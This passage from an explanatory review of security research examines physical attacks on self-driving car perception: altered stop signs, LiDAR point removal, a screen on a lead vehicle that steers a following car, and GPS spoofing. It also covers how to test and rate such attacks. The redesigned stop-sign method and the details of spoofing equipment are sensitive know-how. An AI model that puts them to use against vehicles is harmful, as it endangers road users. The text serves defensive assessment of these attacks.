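Stronger fingerprints can shorten a LiDAR's range. A more complex code needs more pulses for each measurement, but eye safety limits the total power. If the LiDAR divides that power among N pulses, its range falls roughly by a factor of √N, so a code of four pulses would reduce a range of 200 metres to about 100. A wavelength to which eyes are less sensitive might allow more power.

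Software could also look for the attack itself. High-frequency removal leaves a cloud of randomly scattered points that rarely occurs in normal driving. Sato and colleagues expect it to be easy to recognise, but they did not build a detector. A car that recognised the attack could slow down or stop, which would prevent many collisions but would also let anyone with a spoofer stop traffic.

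## Attacks tested on commercial cars and complete driving systems

In 2017, two groups of researchers filmed altered stop signs from moving cars and reached opposite conclusions about whether such signs threatened self-driving cars. Their results were compatible because they had tested different things.

### The stop-sign dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, ran ordinary digital attacks against YOLO, a widely used object detector, on photographs of stop signs. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With the attack that worked best at close range, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of unaltered prints. From 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack made almost no difference.

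Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO clearly misclassified an altered sign only once, as a sports ball, for two frames. They argued that a car would recognise the sign from most distances and could take a majority vote over the frames. But they recorded only two frames a second, so the error may have lasted about a second. They had also designed each attack for a single view of the sign, so the attacks' failure from other distances is weak evidence about attacks designed to work across a range of distances.

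Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues designed such an attack the same year. They covered stop signs with posters or stickers and reported that the signs fooled a neural network both in stationary tests and from a passing car. However, their network was a classifier, which, unlike a detector, did not have to find the sign in the whole scene. The team cropped each frame to the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it.

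In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues pointed out that close cropping removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector also places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.

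| Experiment | What the sign was meant to fool | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, July 2017 | YOLO, from one view | YOLO, from a moving car | Almost no effect |
| Evtimov and colleagues, 2017 | A classifier, from many views | The same kind of classifier, on close crops | Sign misread |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2017 | The same classifier | Two detectors, on whole frames | Sign detected |

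The October test used real footage of real signs, so losses in printing or filming can't explain why the detectors weren't fooled. The signs failed because they had been designed for a different kind of model. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that it was impossible.

Within two months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made physical objects that fooled both detectors, but they had to change the signs' appearance greatly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, agreed that the earlier stickers were not enough to fool detectors, so they designed new ones that hid a real stop sign or made a detector report one that wasn't there. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN. A person would probably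 notice its patterns but still recognise a stop sign.

By 2018, researchers could make a physical sign that fooled a detector they had studied. None of these experiments tested a car that used the detector's output.

### A production car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested the sign-recognition system of a production car. They had no access to its software, so they used a transfer attack, designing altered speed-limit signs against their own networks in the hope that the signs would also fool the car. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work.

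To avoid printing hundreds of ineffective signs, the researchers showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television and filmed them from various positions. They kept about 100 that fooled a second network from more than 90% of the positions where it read the original correctly. They then chose a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. The car drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h while they recorded the system's output from the car's internal network.

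About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap. All the printed signs had already passed the screening, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often a new adversarial sign would work. If 16 of 40 printed signs worked, for example, that would be about 1% of the original candidates, although some of the rejected ones might have worked too. But an attacker can screen signs in the same way and needs only one that works.

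Whether an attack succeeded also depends on how the study defines success. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car reported the false speed limit they had chosen, or if the recognition system froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is reasonable, whereas a study of hiding attacks would count it as a success.

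Other researchers have attacked functions that control the car. According to Morgulis and colleagues, Tencent's Keen Security Lab turned on a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes false road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot along a fake lane into oncoming traffic.

### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

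A result from one car may not apply to any other. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four recent car models from popular brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They named five models, including a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry, but did not reveal which four they had tested.

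Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that had already worked on models they were not designed for: RP₂, SIB and FTE. RP₂ came from Eykholt and colleagues, while SIB and FTE are named after the papers "Seeing isn't Believing" and "Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles". FTE had previously worked on a commercial car of unknown make. None of the three original teams had published its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks. Their versions of RP₂ and FTE matched the original success rates to within three percentage points, and their version of SIB did better than the original.

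The researchers made two versions of each attack, one using YOLO v5 and the other using Faster R-CNN as a stand-in for the cars' unknown software. They applied the attacks to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five recognition functions to test against six attack versions, or 30 combinations. A person drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

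| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Stop-sign combinations that worked | Speed-limit combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| All | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 12 | 0 of 18 |

Every car recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, about an eighth of the average in the original papers.

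Both successful attacks were on stop-sign recognition in the same car, the one that also recognised speed limits. RP₂ had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks but hid the stop sign from this car in all three runs, while FTE had the highest rate and failed in every test. Published transfer rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on a commercial car.

Three runs are too few to be sure about any one combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But it is extremely unlikely that 28 such attacks would all fail every run, so the low overall rate is much more reliable than a zero for any one combination.

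Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they included the sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and counted every vehicle each brand sold as if it had the same system as the model they tested.

### Cars that remember signs

The researchers suspected that some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. To check, they parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been.

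In every run, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. The car that recognised both kinds of sign kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot. It displayed speed limits only when it reached the sign's former position, even if the sign had been gone for a minute. An ordinary object tracker usually drops an object within three seconds. Wang and colleagues inferred that these cars store a sign's type and location until they have driven past it, a behaviour they call spatial memorization, but they could not inspect the software to confirm this.

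Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single detection defeats the attack. It also makes it easier to create a false sign, because a single false detection is enough. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect and remember a sign, and that the attack works at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

- a hiding attack works with probability pᵐ
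- a creating attack works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Detection moments | Hiding, 90% success per moment | Creating, 10% success per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once and has 20 chances to detect one, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time will usually fail, and an attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time will usually succeed. Gilmer and colleagues say that cars must already handle pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts. A car with this kind of memory might keep displaying such a sign after the pedestrian has turned away.

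A hiding attack that fails because of glare or a bad angle will probably fail for several moments in a row. Because successive moments are not independent, the attack will succeed on more drives than the formula predicts.

The number of moments also depends on speed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only about three seconds at 35 mph. If each moment lasts a second, the rooftop test was closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one. The cars therefore had many more chances to detect the sign than they would at normal road speeds, where hiding attacks may succeed more often than the 6.67% measured in the test.

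### A success rate for the whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measure that other researchers can calculate without buying a car. They divide the distance d over which a detector can see an ordinary sign into n segments, and measure the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack works in each segment. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise a sign, each segment contains d/(nvt) detection moments. The success rates for the whole approach are then

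SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for creating

where Π means multiplying over all the segments. For example, suppose an attack works in every frame of one segment and in no frame of another. The usual average is 50%, but the new measure gives 0% for hiding and 100% for creating.

The researchers printed stop signs for each of the three attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres and applied the new measure. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of 0.05 to 1 second. "Other models" in the table means six academic detectors that the attacks were not designed for.

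| Hiding attack | Own model, by frame | Own model, by approach | Other models, by frame | Other models, by approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The revised figures depend heavily on t, which nobody has measured. The cars memorised a sign even after a one-second display, the shortest tested, so t could be anything up to one second. For RP₂ at 35 mph, the formula gives about 20% if t is one second and 4% if it is half a second. The 6.6% is an average over guesses about the car, and the formula assumes that moments are independent. The formula is better suited to comparing attacks than to predicting how often a driver would miss a sign.

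Measuring success by approach instead of by frame reverses the ranking of SIB's hiding and creating attacks. On the model they were designed for, the creating attack was only about a third as successful as the hiding attack by frame, but by approach it succeeded 87.6% of the time, against 45.1% for hiding. The gap was wider on other models, at 64.2% against 12.4%. Some technical improvements also look less useful when measured by approach. A design for creating false signs at a wider range of distances raised the by-frame success rate by 22 percentage points, but the by-approach rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

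Wang and colleagues did not test creating attacks on the four commercial cars. The prediction that these attacks would be easier is plausible, but it comes from the formula and academic models.

### Why the success rate fell

The model, the physical conditions and what counted as success all changed between the 51.6% and 6.67% results, and both figures are for models the attacks weren't designed for. The original papers had also used printed signs and real cameras, so the drop doesn't measure how much success an attack loses when it moves from a computer to the physical world.

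| Success rate | Models attacked | Signs | Unit of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6% | Academic models and one unknown car, in the original papers | Mostly stop signs | Mostly frames |
| 39.1% | Six academic models | Stop signs | Frames |
| 12.6% | The same six models | Stop signs | Approaches, calculated |
| 6.67% | Four commercial cars | Stop signs and speed limits | Approaches, observed |

The second and third rows show the effect of system design most clearly because they use the same models and footage. Counting by approach cuts the success rate by about two thirds, if the formula represents memory correctly. The last two rows differ in the models, the speed and the signs. For stop signs alone, the commercial cars' rate was 2 in 12, or 16.7%, which is slightly higher than the calculated 12.6%, but 12 combinations are too few to distinguish the two rates.

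Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car that showed no memory still resisted all six. Perhaps its detector was too different from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN for the attacks to transfer. The car that was fooled did have memory, so the two successful attacks must have hidden the stop sign for the whole approach.

The researchers couldn't isolate how much of the attacks' effect was lost between digital images and printed signs, because manufacturers keep their recognition software closed. They would have needed to feed the altered images directly into a commercial car's software and then show the same car the printed signs. Map data can't explain the attacks' failures, since no map would list a temporary sign on a car-park roof. On a real road, though, a car that uses a map might know about a stop sign even if its camera missed it.

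### From a missed detection to a missed stop

A sign shown on a dashboard is only advice to the driver. In an earlier study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the same group (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) combined real measurements with simulated driving to test whether altered stop signs would make an automated car fail to stop. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, and filmed each sign at distances from 45 metres down to 4, as a car approaching a roadside sign would see it. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band.

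Next, they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the measured rates. The rest of the system included an object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard steering and speed controllers. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five combinations made the car run the stop sign, though the most successful had hidden the sign in 71.2% of frames on average.

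The attacks worked best at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. SIB hid the sign well at longer distances, but between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still detected it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

The 71.2% is also misleading because it mostly reflects the detector's short range. It is the result for RP₂ against YOLO v2, an older detector that never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The calculation averages misses over all nine distance bands, and would give the unaltered sign an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

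Wang and colleagues used these results to design a stronger attack. Earlier attacks were optimised with equal weight on every size at which the sign could appear in the image. But a sign's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. The sign only doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres, but it grows through all the larger sizes in the last 20 metres, which take the same time to cover. The share of frames at apparent size s is proportional to 1/s².

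The new design is trained on sizes in that proportion, excluding distances at which the car could no longer stop or the detector would miss the sign anyway. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign in ten runs at each speed.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
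| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result needed an extra adjustment that smoothed the pattern. On average, the redesigned attacks caused a violation in about 70% of runs, compared with about 20% for weighting the sizes alone and about 28% for restricting the distances alone. This is strong evidence that the earlier zeros came partly from how researchers had designed the attacks, so they don't show that cars are immune to altered signs.

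The 0% success rates also depended on how hard the car could brake. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, but at a more comfortable 3.4 m/s² it needs 36. With the gentler braking, the original FTE attack made the car drive through the stop sign in 20% of trials if the tracker dropped a sign after six missed frames, and in 50% if it dropped the sign after five. The redesigned attack succeeded in every trial with both tracker settings.

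The simulation may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. It deleted each detection independently, so long runs of misses were rare. If an attack has a 60% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it hides the sign in any given six consecutive frames is less than 5%. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, and six in a row would be enough to make the tracker drop the sign.

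Even with an older attack on pedestrian detection, a printed T-shirt meant to hide its wearer, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of Wang and colleagues' simulated runs. Their redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

The stop signs were redesigned using full knowledge of the detector. The later tests on commercial cars did not include them because nobody had shown that they worked on other models, so it is unknown whether designing signs around braking distance would have hidden more of them from the four cars.

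### Steering a car from the vehicle in front

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes JackZebra, an attack that travels with its target, unlike a fixed sign that each car passes only once. The attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and uses a screen on the back of the vehicle to show patterns designed to make the following car steer left, right or straight on. A rear-facing camera tracks the car's response, and if the car doesn't turn sharply enough, the system switches to a stronger pattern. The aim is to lead the car to a place the attacker chooses without causing a crash or an obvious mistake.

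In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack led the car to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, which steer mainly from camera images. Across both models, success fell as the routes got longer, from 25 of 26 attempts with one intersection to 20 of 26 with three. The researchers also tested one route under 14 combinations of weather and light, and the attack failed to lead the car all the way in three of them. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two, and a low sun changed its colours in the third.

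Sun and colleagues don't report how often the victim would follow the same vehicle with a blank screen. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the patterns and how much from the vehicle directly ahead turning the wrong way. They did measure whether the victim's steering changed in the intended direction each time the pattern switched. SimLingo's did so 73.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the pattern had no effect and the steering was equally likely to change either way.

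The physical trial was much simpler than the simulation. It used two small model cars indoors. The attacking car drove in front and showed a fixed sequence of patterns on a phone, and the victim followed with a camera. A computer running TCP received the camera's images over Wi-Fi and sent back steering commands. The researchers had set the victim to go straight.

| Room | Pattern shown | Average steering angle | Steering changes in the intended direction |
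|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.4° right | – |
| 1 | Left | 20.5° left | 75.0% |
| 1 | Straight | 5.3° left | 80.0% |
| 1 | Right | 13.1° right | 90.9% |
| 2 | None | 0.3° right | – |
| 2 | Right | 10.0° right | 100% |
| 2 | Straight | 0.2° right | 100% |

Overall, the steering changed as intended 83.3% of the time in the first room and 100% in the second. A pattern on a real screen, seen through a real camera, can therefore steer this driving model in both directions. The trial doesn't show that the attack can hijack a route, because the victim had no destination of its own and met no intersections. The sequence was also fixed, so the trial didn't test the feedback that is meant to keep the victim on the attacker's route.

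The size of the car matters partly because it affects how large a screen the attack needs. In the simulation, the attacker drove about 12 metres ahead. At that distance, a screen would have to be 3.6 metres wide, about twice the width of an ordinary car, to fill as much of the camera's view as a phone screen 15 centimetres wide would half a metre from the model car's camera. Sunlight would also make a screen on a real road harder to see, a problem the indoor trial avoided.

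A full-size car is also heavier and faster, and the attack would have to adjust to its slower response to steering. The car may check its camera against LiDAR, a map and its planned route. Sun and colleagues tested patterns on models the patterns weren't designed for, but these were other versions of TCP, which are probably much closer to the original than a manufacturer's private software would be. In the tests on commercial cars, whose software was unknown to the attackers, 28 of the 30 sign attacks had no effect.

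## Designing a feasibility test and judging risk from it

Few studies follow a sensor attack all the way from edited numbers to a finished product. Khan and Hasan stopped at recorded data, while Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars but could not run the altered images through the cars' closed software. A researcher who wants to know how much danger a digital result represents has to connect these stages, which takes six steps:

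1. State the attacker's access and equipment.
2. Measure what the sensor reports when the attacker's signal reaches it.
3. Fit a model of the feasible set to the measurements.
4. Rerun the digital attack inside that set.
5. Try the resulting signals on hardware that played no part in the fit.
6. Test the whole product.

The explanation below uses an invented example. A wristband calls for help when its accelerometer readings look like a fall, and an attacker wants to trigger false calls with sound.

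### From a stated attacker to a tested product

The description of the attacker has to be precise enough for someone else to check whether the test kept to it. In *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, Xu, Han and colleagues grade spoofing equipment by its cost, whether it is larger than a mug and whether it works from more than 5 metres away. They also record whether the victim could notice the attack. In the wristband example, the attacker has a loudspeaker that is smaller than a mug and costs less than $1,000. The attacker stands 2 metres away for up to a minute and never touches the victim's wristband, but owns an identical one.

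Giechaskiel and colleagues limit their attacker only by peak voltage, so the attacker can use any amplifier or antenna. This assumption suits a designer who wants a safety margin, because a product that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones. But a successful attack doesn't show whether a person with a small loudspeaker could repeat it.

In the second step, the researcher plays sounds of different frequencies and strengths at several wristbands, with silence between sounds, and records the wristbands' readings. In the third step, the researcher uses these recordings to build a model that predicts the reading from the sound and the wristband's true motion. The researcher should fit the model to some of the recordings and check its predictions on the rest.

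A model can make the feasible set too large or too small. If the set is too large, the digital attack will find sounds that don't have the predicted effect, and the hardware test will reveal the mistake. Nothing later in the test will reveal a set that is too small, because the attack will never try some of the sounds that would have worked. The researcher should therefore also play some sounds whose predicted effects are weak, to check that the model hasn't excluded a real attack.

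In the fourth step, the researcher searches over sounds, using the model to predict the accelerometer's output. In the fifth, the researcher plays the best sounds at wristbands that were not used to fit the model. An attack tested only on the wristbands used for the fit may depend on a peculiarity of one chip, such as its exact resonant frequency. Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their review of driving tests, similarly distinguish real-world data used to build a method from real-world data used to evaluate it.

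In the last step, someone wears the wristband and the researcher counts how often it calls for help. The product might wait 20 seconds after detecting a fall and cancel the call if the arm moves normally, so a false detection doesn't always lead to a call.

### Three comparisons

The hardware test needs trials without an attack and trials with an unoptimised signal of equal strength, because the wristband will sometimes mistake an ordinary movement for a fall, and any loud noise may make this more common. Similarly, in Yin and Zhang's simulated robot tests, a random patch alone made the robots fail more often.

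A control sound must match the optimised sound's strength at the frequencies that affect the sensor. Random noise of equal total strength would make the optimised sound look more effective than it is, because much of the noise's energy is at frequencies that barely move the accelerometer's mass. A fairer control is to play each optimised sound during a movement it wasn't designed for, which keeps the volume and frequencies the same and removes only the fit between sound and movement.

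The remaining comparison is between the digital and physical versions of the same attack. To match the two, the researcher can mount the wristband on a platform that reproduces recorded arm movements. The digital version adds the predicted effect of a sound to the recorded readings and runs the wristband's own software on the result. The physical version plays that sound while the platform repeats the movement. If the physical version used new movements or different software, any drop in success could come from those changes.

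### The share of digital success that survives

The survival share measures how many digital successes also work physically:

survival share = attacks that succeed both digitally and physically / attacks that succeed digitally

Suppose the researcher tests 100 movements that are not falls. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Test | Result in 100 movements |
|---|---|
| Hardware, no sound | 2 false detections |
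| Hardware, unoptimised sound of equal strength | 9 false detections |
| Digital, any values allowed | 90 false detections |
| Digital, inside the fitted feasible set | 40 false detections |
| Hardware, sounds found inside the feasible set | 25 false detections |
| Whole product, same sounds | 10 false calls |

Of the 40 attacks that succeeded digitally inside the feasible set, 22 also succeeded on hardware, so the survival share is 22/40, or 55%. Three other sounds failed digitally but succeeded on hardware. Dividing all 25 hardware successes by 40 would give 62.5%, which counts those three as survivors. This ratio can even exceed 100%, as it would for some camera attacks in *Phantom Menace* that did more harm on a real robot arm than in simulation.

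Some of the 22 successes may owe little to optimisation, since the unoptimised sound caused nine false detections. Optimisation accounts for the difference between 25 and 9, or 16 percentage points. The researcher should report this difference and the two success rates alongside the survival share, because an attack that succeeds digitally in only 2 of 100 attempts, and physically in both of those cases, has a survival share of 100% but poses little danger.

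The result also depends on which digital attack the researcher starts from. Suppose she takes the 90 unconstrained successes, plays the closest sound the loudspeaker can produce for each, and only six work. The survival share is then 7%, but an attacker who plans within the loudspeaker's limits succeeds 25 times. The low share mostly reflects how poorly the original attack suited a loudspeaker, so it doesn't show that the danger almost disappears outside the computer.

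### What thirty trials can show

Physical trials are slow, so researchers often run only a few dozen. If an attack succeeds in 2 of 30 independent trials, the observed rate p is 6.7%, but the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 2 successes in 30, the interval runs from about 2% to 21%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −2% to 16%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit that is too low.

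If an attack fails in all 30 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a true rate of 10%, the probability of 30 straight failures would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a success.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they rarely are when they share a car or a patch. If one printed patch has a colour error that ruins the attack, it will fail on every drive, and ten drives with that patch provide little more information than one. A rough correction replaces n with an effective number of trials:

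n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per patch and ρ is the correlation between results from the same patch. ρ is 0 if sharing a patch makes no difference, and 1 if each patch either always works or always fails. The next table applies the formula to three patches that each fail ten times.

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10% |
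| 0.1 | 16 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

A researcher with only three patches can't estimate ρ well and should at least report the results for each patch separately. She would usually learn more from printing 20 more patches than from driving past the same three another 20 times.

The same problem affects the commercial-car tests, in which 2 of 30 combinations of attack and sign recognition worked. The interval of 2% to 21% is based on that count, but both successes were on the same car. Only one of the four car models was therefore shown to be vulnerable, which gives a Wilson interval of about 5% to 70% for the share of models that are vulnerable. Even this interval is valid only if the four were a random sample of models on the road, and the researchers chose them from popular brands.

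### When an attack fails on hardware

An attack may fail because of the tester's equipment or method, even if the sensor is vulnerable. In the nine-LiDAR study, one sensor looked almost immune to false points partly because the team had no laser of the right wavelength. In other tests, a loudspeaker may distort the sound, a projector may point slightly to one side, or the digital search may have missed a better signal. A reader can't distinguish these failures from real resistance using the success rate alone.

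A negative result is more convincing if the same equipment has just succeeded against a sensor known to be vulnerable. In the wristband test, the researcher could also put a reference microphone next to the accelerometer to confirm that the sound arrived at the intended strength. If it did and the accelerometer's readings still didn't change, poor aim can't explain the failure.

The researcher should then make the attack easier than it would be for the stated attacker, for example by moving the loudspeaker closer or letting the search use the wristband's live readings to improve the sound. If the attack still fails, an attacker 2 metres away without live readings has little chance of making that method work. If it succeeds only with these advantages, the researcher has learned which limit protects the wristband and can ask how long that limit will last.

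Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, propose that assessors of car electronics give a component no credit for resisting an attack until the required evidence exists. A description of its countermeasures doesn't count. They cite a cipher with an added check that caught single flipped bits but failed against lasers, which typically flip several neighbouring bits at once. For the most serious cases, they require test results on hardware that represents the production version, and they have assessors reopen the decision whenever someone publishes an attack on a similar component.

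Even when a test shows convincingly that attacks fail, the result applies only to the attacks the researcher tried. Xu and colleagues identified 103 ways spoofed sensor data could lead a robotic vehicle to take a wrong action, and earlier papers had demonstrated only 26.

### Rating feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434

Carmakers need to compare sensor attacks with other threats, such as stolen keys and malware. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility to give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard offers three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five kinds of effort, as Breier and Hou set out:

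| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

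A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, rated a digital attack that they had tested in simulation. The attacker falsifies the lane position that a car's internal network carries to its steering controller. They scored one version that needs only recorded network traffic and another that needs confidential design data. The next table gives their two scores, followed by illustrative scores for a longer break-in and for hiding an object from a moving car's LiDAR with a self-aiming laser.

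| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False lane position, recorded traffic only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |
| False lane position, design data needed | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
| Recorded traffic only, with up to six months to break in (illustrative) | 17 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| LiDAR removal, first team to build it (illustrative) | 17 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 36 | Very low |
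| LiDAR removal, expert who copies a published design (illustrative) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 21 | Low |
| LiDAR removal, buyer of a finished device (illustrative) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | High |

The high rating for the digital attack depends on the attacker having direct access to the input. ud din and Ahmed allow a week because they assume the attacker only has to record and analyse traffic, not find a vulnerability. But the attacker must also get between the lane sensor and the steering controller. If that takes up to six months, the total rises from 8 to 24. A week may be realistic for some cars, since thieves have already used cheap devices to reach internal networks through parts accessible from outside.

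In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used ISO/SAE 21434 to rate digital and physical attacks on vehicle cameras. They list several attacks on already digitised images as remote and requiring only standard equipment. One of these received a risk value of 4, the same as an attack that blinds the camera with light. They warn that attackers often need to break into another component before they can reach the images. Rating only the image manipulation will therefore make the digital attack look easier than it is.

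For the LiDAR attack, the rating depends mostly on whether someone else has already developed it. Breier and Hou found a similar spread for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to bypass a car's software checks. It scored 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with easy access to the hardware. They recommend using the follower's score for known attacks, because cars can stay in use for well over a decade. If the impact is severe, the LiDAR attack's risk value would be 2 for the first team and 5 for someone who can buy a finished device.

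Another of the standard's example methods rates attacks only by how the attacker reaches the target. Attacks over a network get a high rating, and attacks that require physical access get a very low one, however easy they are. A roadside laser doesn't fit either category well. Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their own reference scores and say it needs a separate interpretation.

The five factors don't include the attack's success rate, so an attack that works once in 20 attempts gets the same score as one that works every time, if both take the same effort. ud din and Ahmed noticed a similar gap for detection. Under the standard, their hidden attack received the same maximum risk value as cruder ones that monitoring software caught easily. They propose multiplying part of the risk formula by the share of the attack that escapes detection. An assessor could treat a measured physical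 success rate the same way, but multiplying by the rate for a single attempt would understate the danger from someone who can aim at every passing car, because a 5% success rate over 200 cars would still produce about ten successes.

### Satellite navigation, a sensor under attack

Attackers already spoof satellite-navigation receivers outside the laboratory. Civilian signals are weak when they reach the ground, and most use a public format with no proof of origin, so a transmitter can imitate them. Professional signal simulators cost between $20,000 and $50,000, according to Xu and colleagues, but one team misled self-driving vehicles with a pen-sized radio that cost $223.

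In 2013, students from the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to steer a luxury yacht off course. This was a system-level test, but the students had their equipment on board, an advantage most attackers wouldn't have. In 2017, about 20 ships in the Black Sea reported positions miles from where they were, probably because of spoofing. In 2019, Iranian forces seized the tanker *Stena Impero*, and analysts at the shipping-data company Lloyd's List Intelligence concluded that false signals had probably led it into Iranian waters.

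By 2026, the same company was reporting frequent signs of spoofing in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov, the Red Sea near Sudan, and Russian ports in the Baltic and Arctic. These reports are based on the positions that ships broadcast. They can't be used to count attacks, because one transmitter can affect many ships and a crew can deliberately broadcast a false position.

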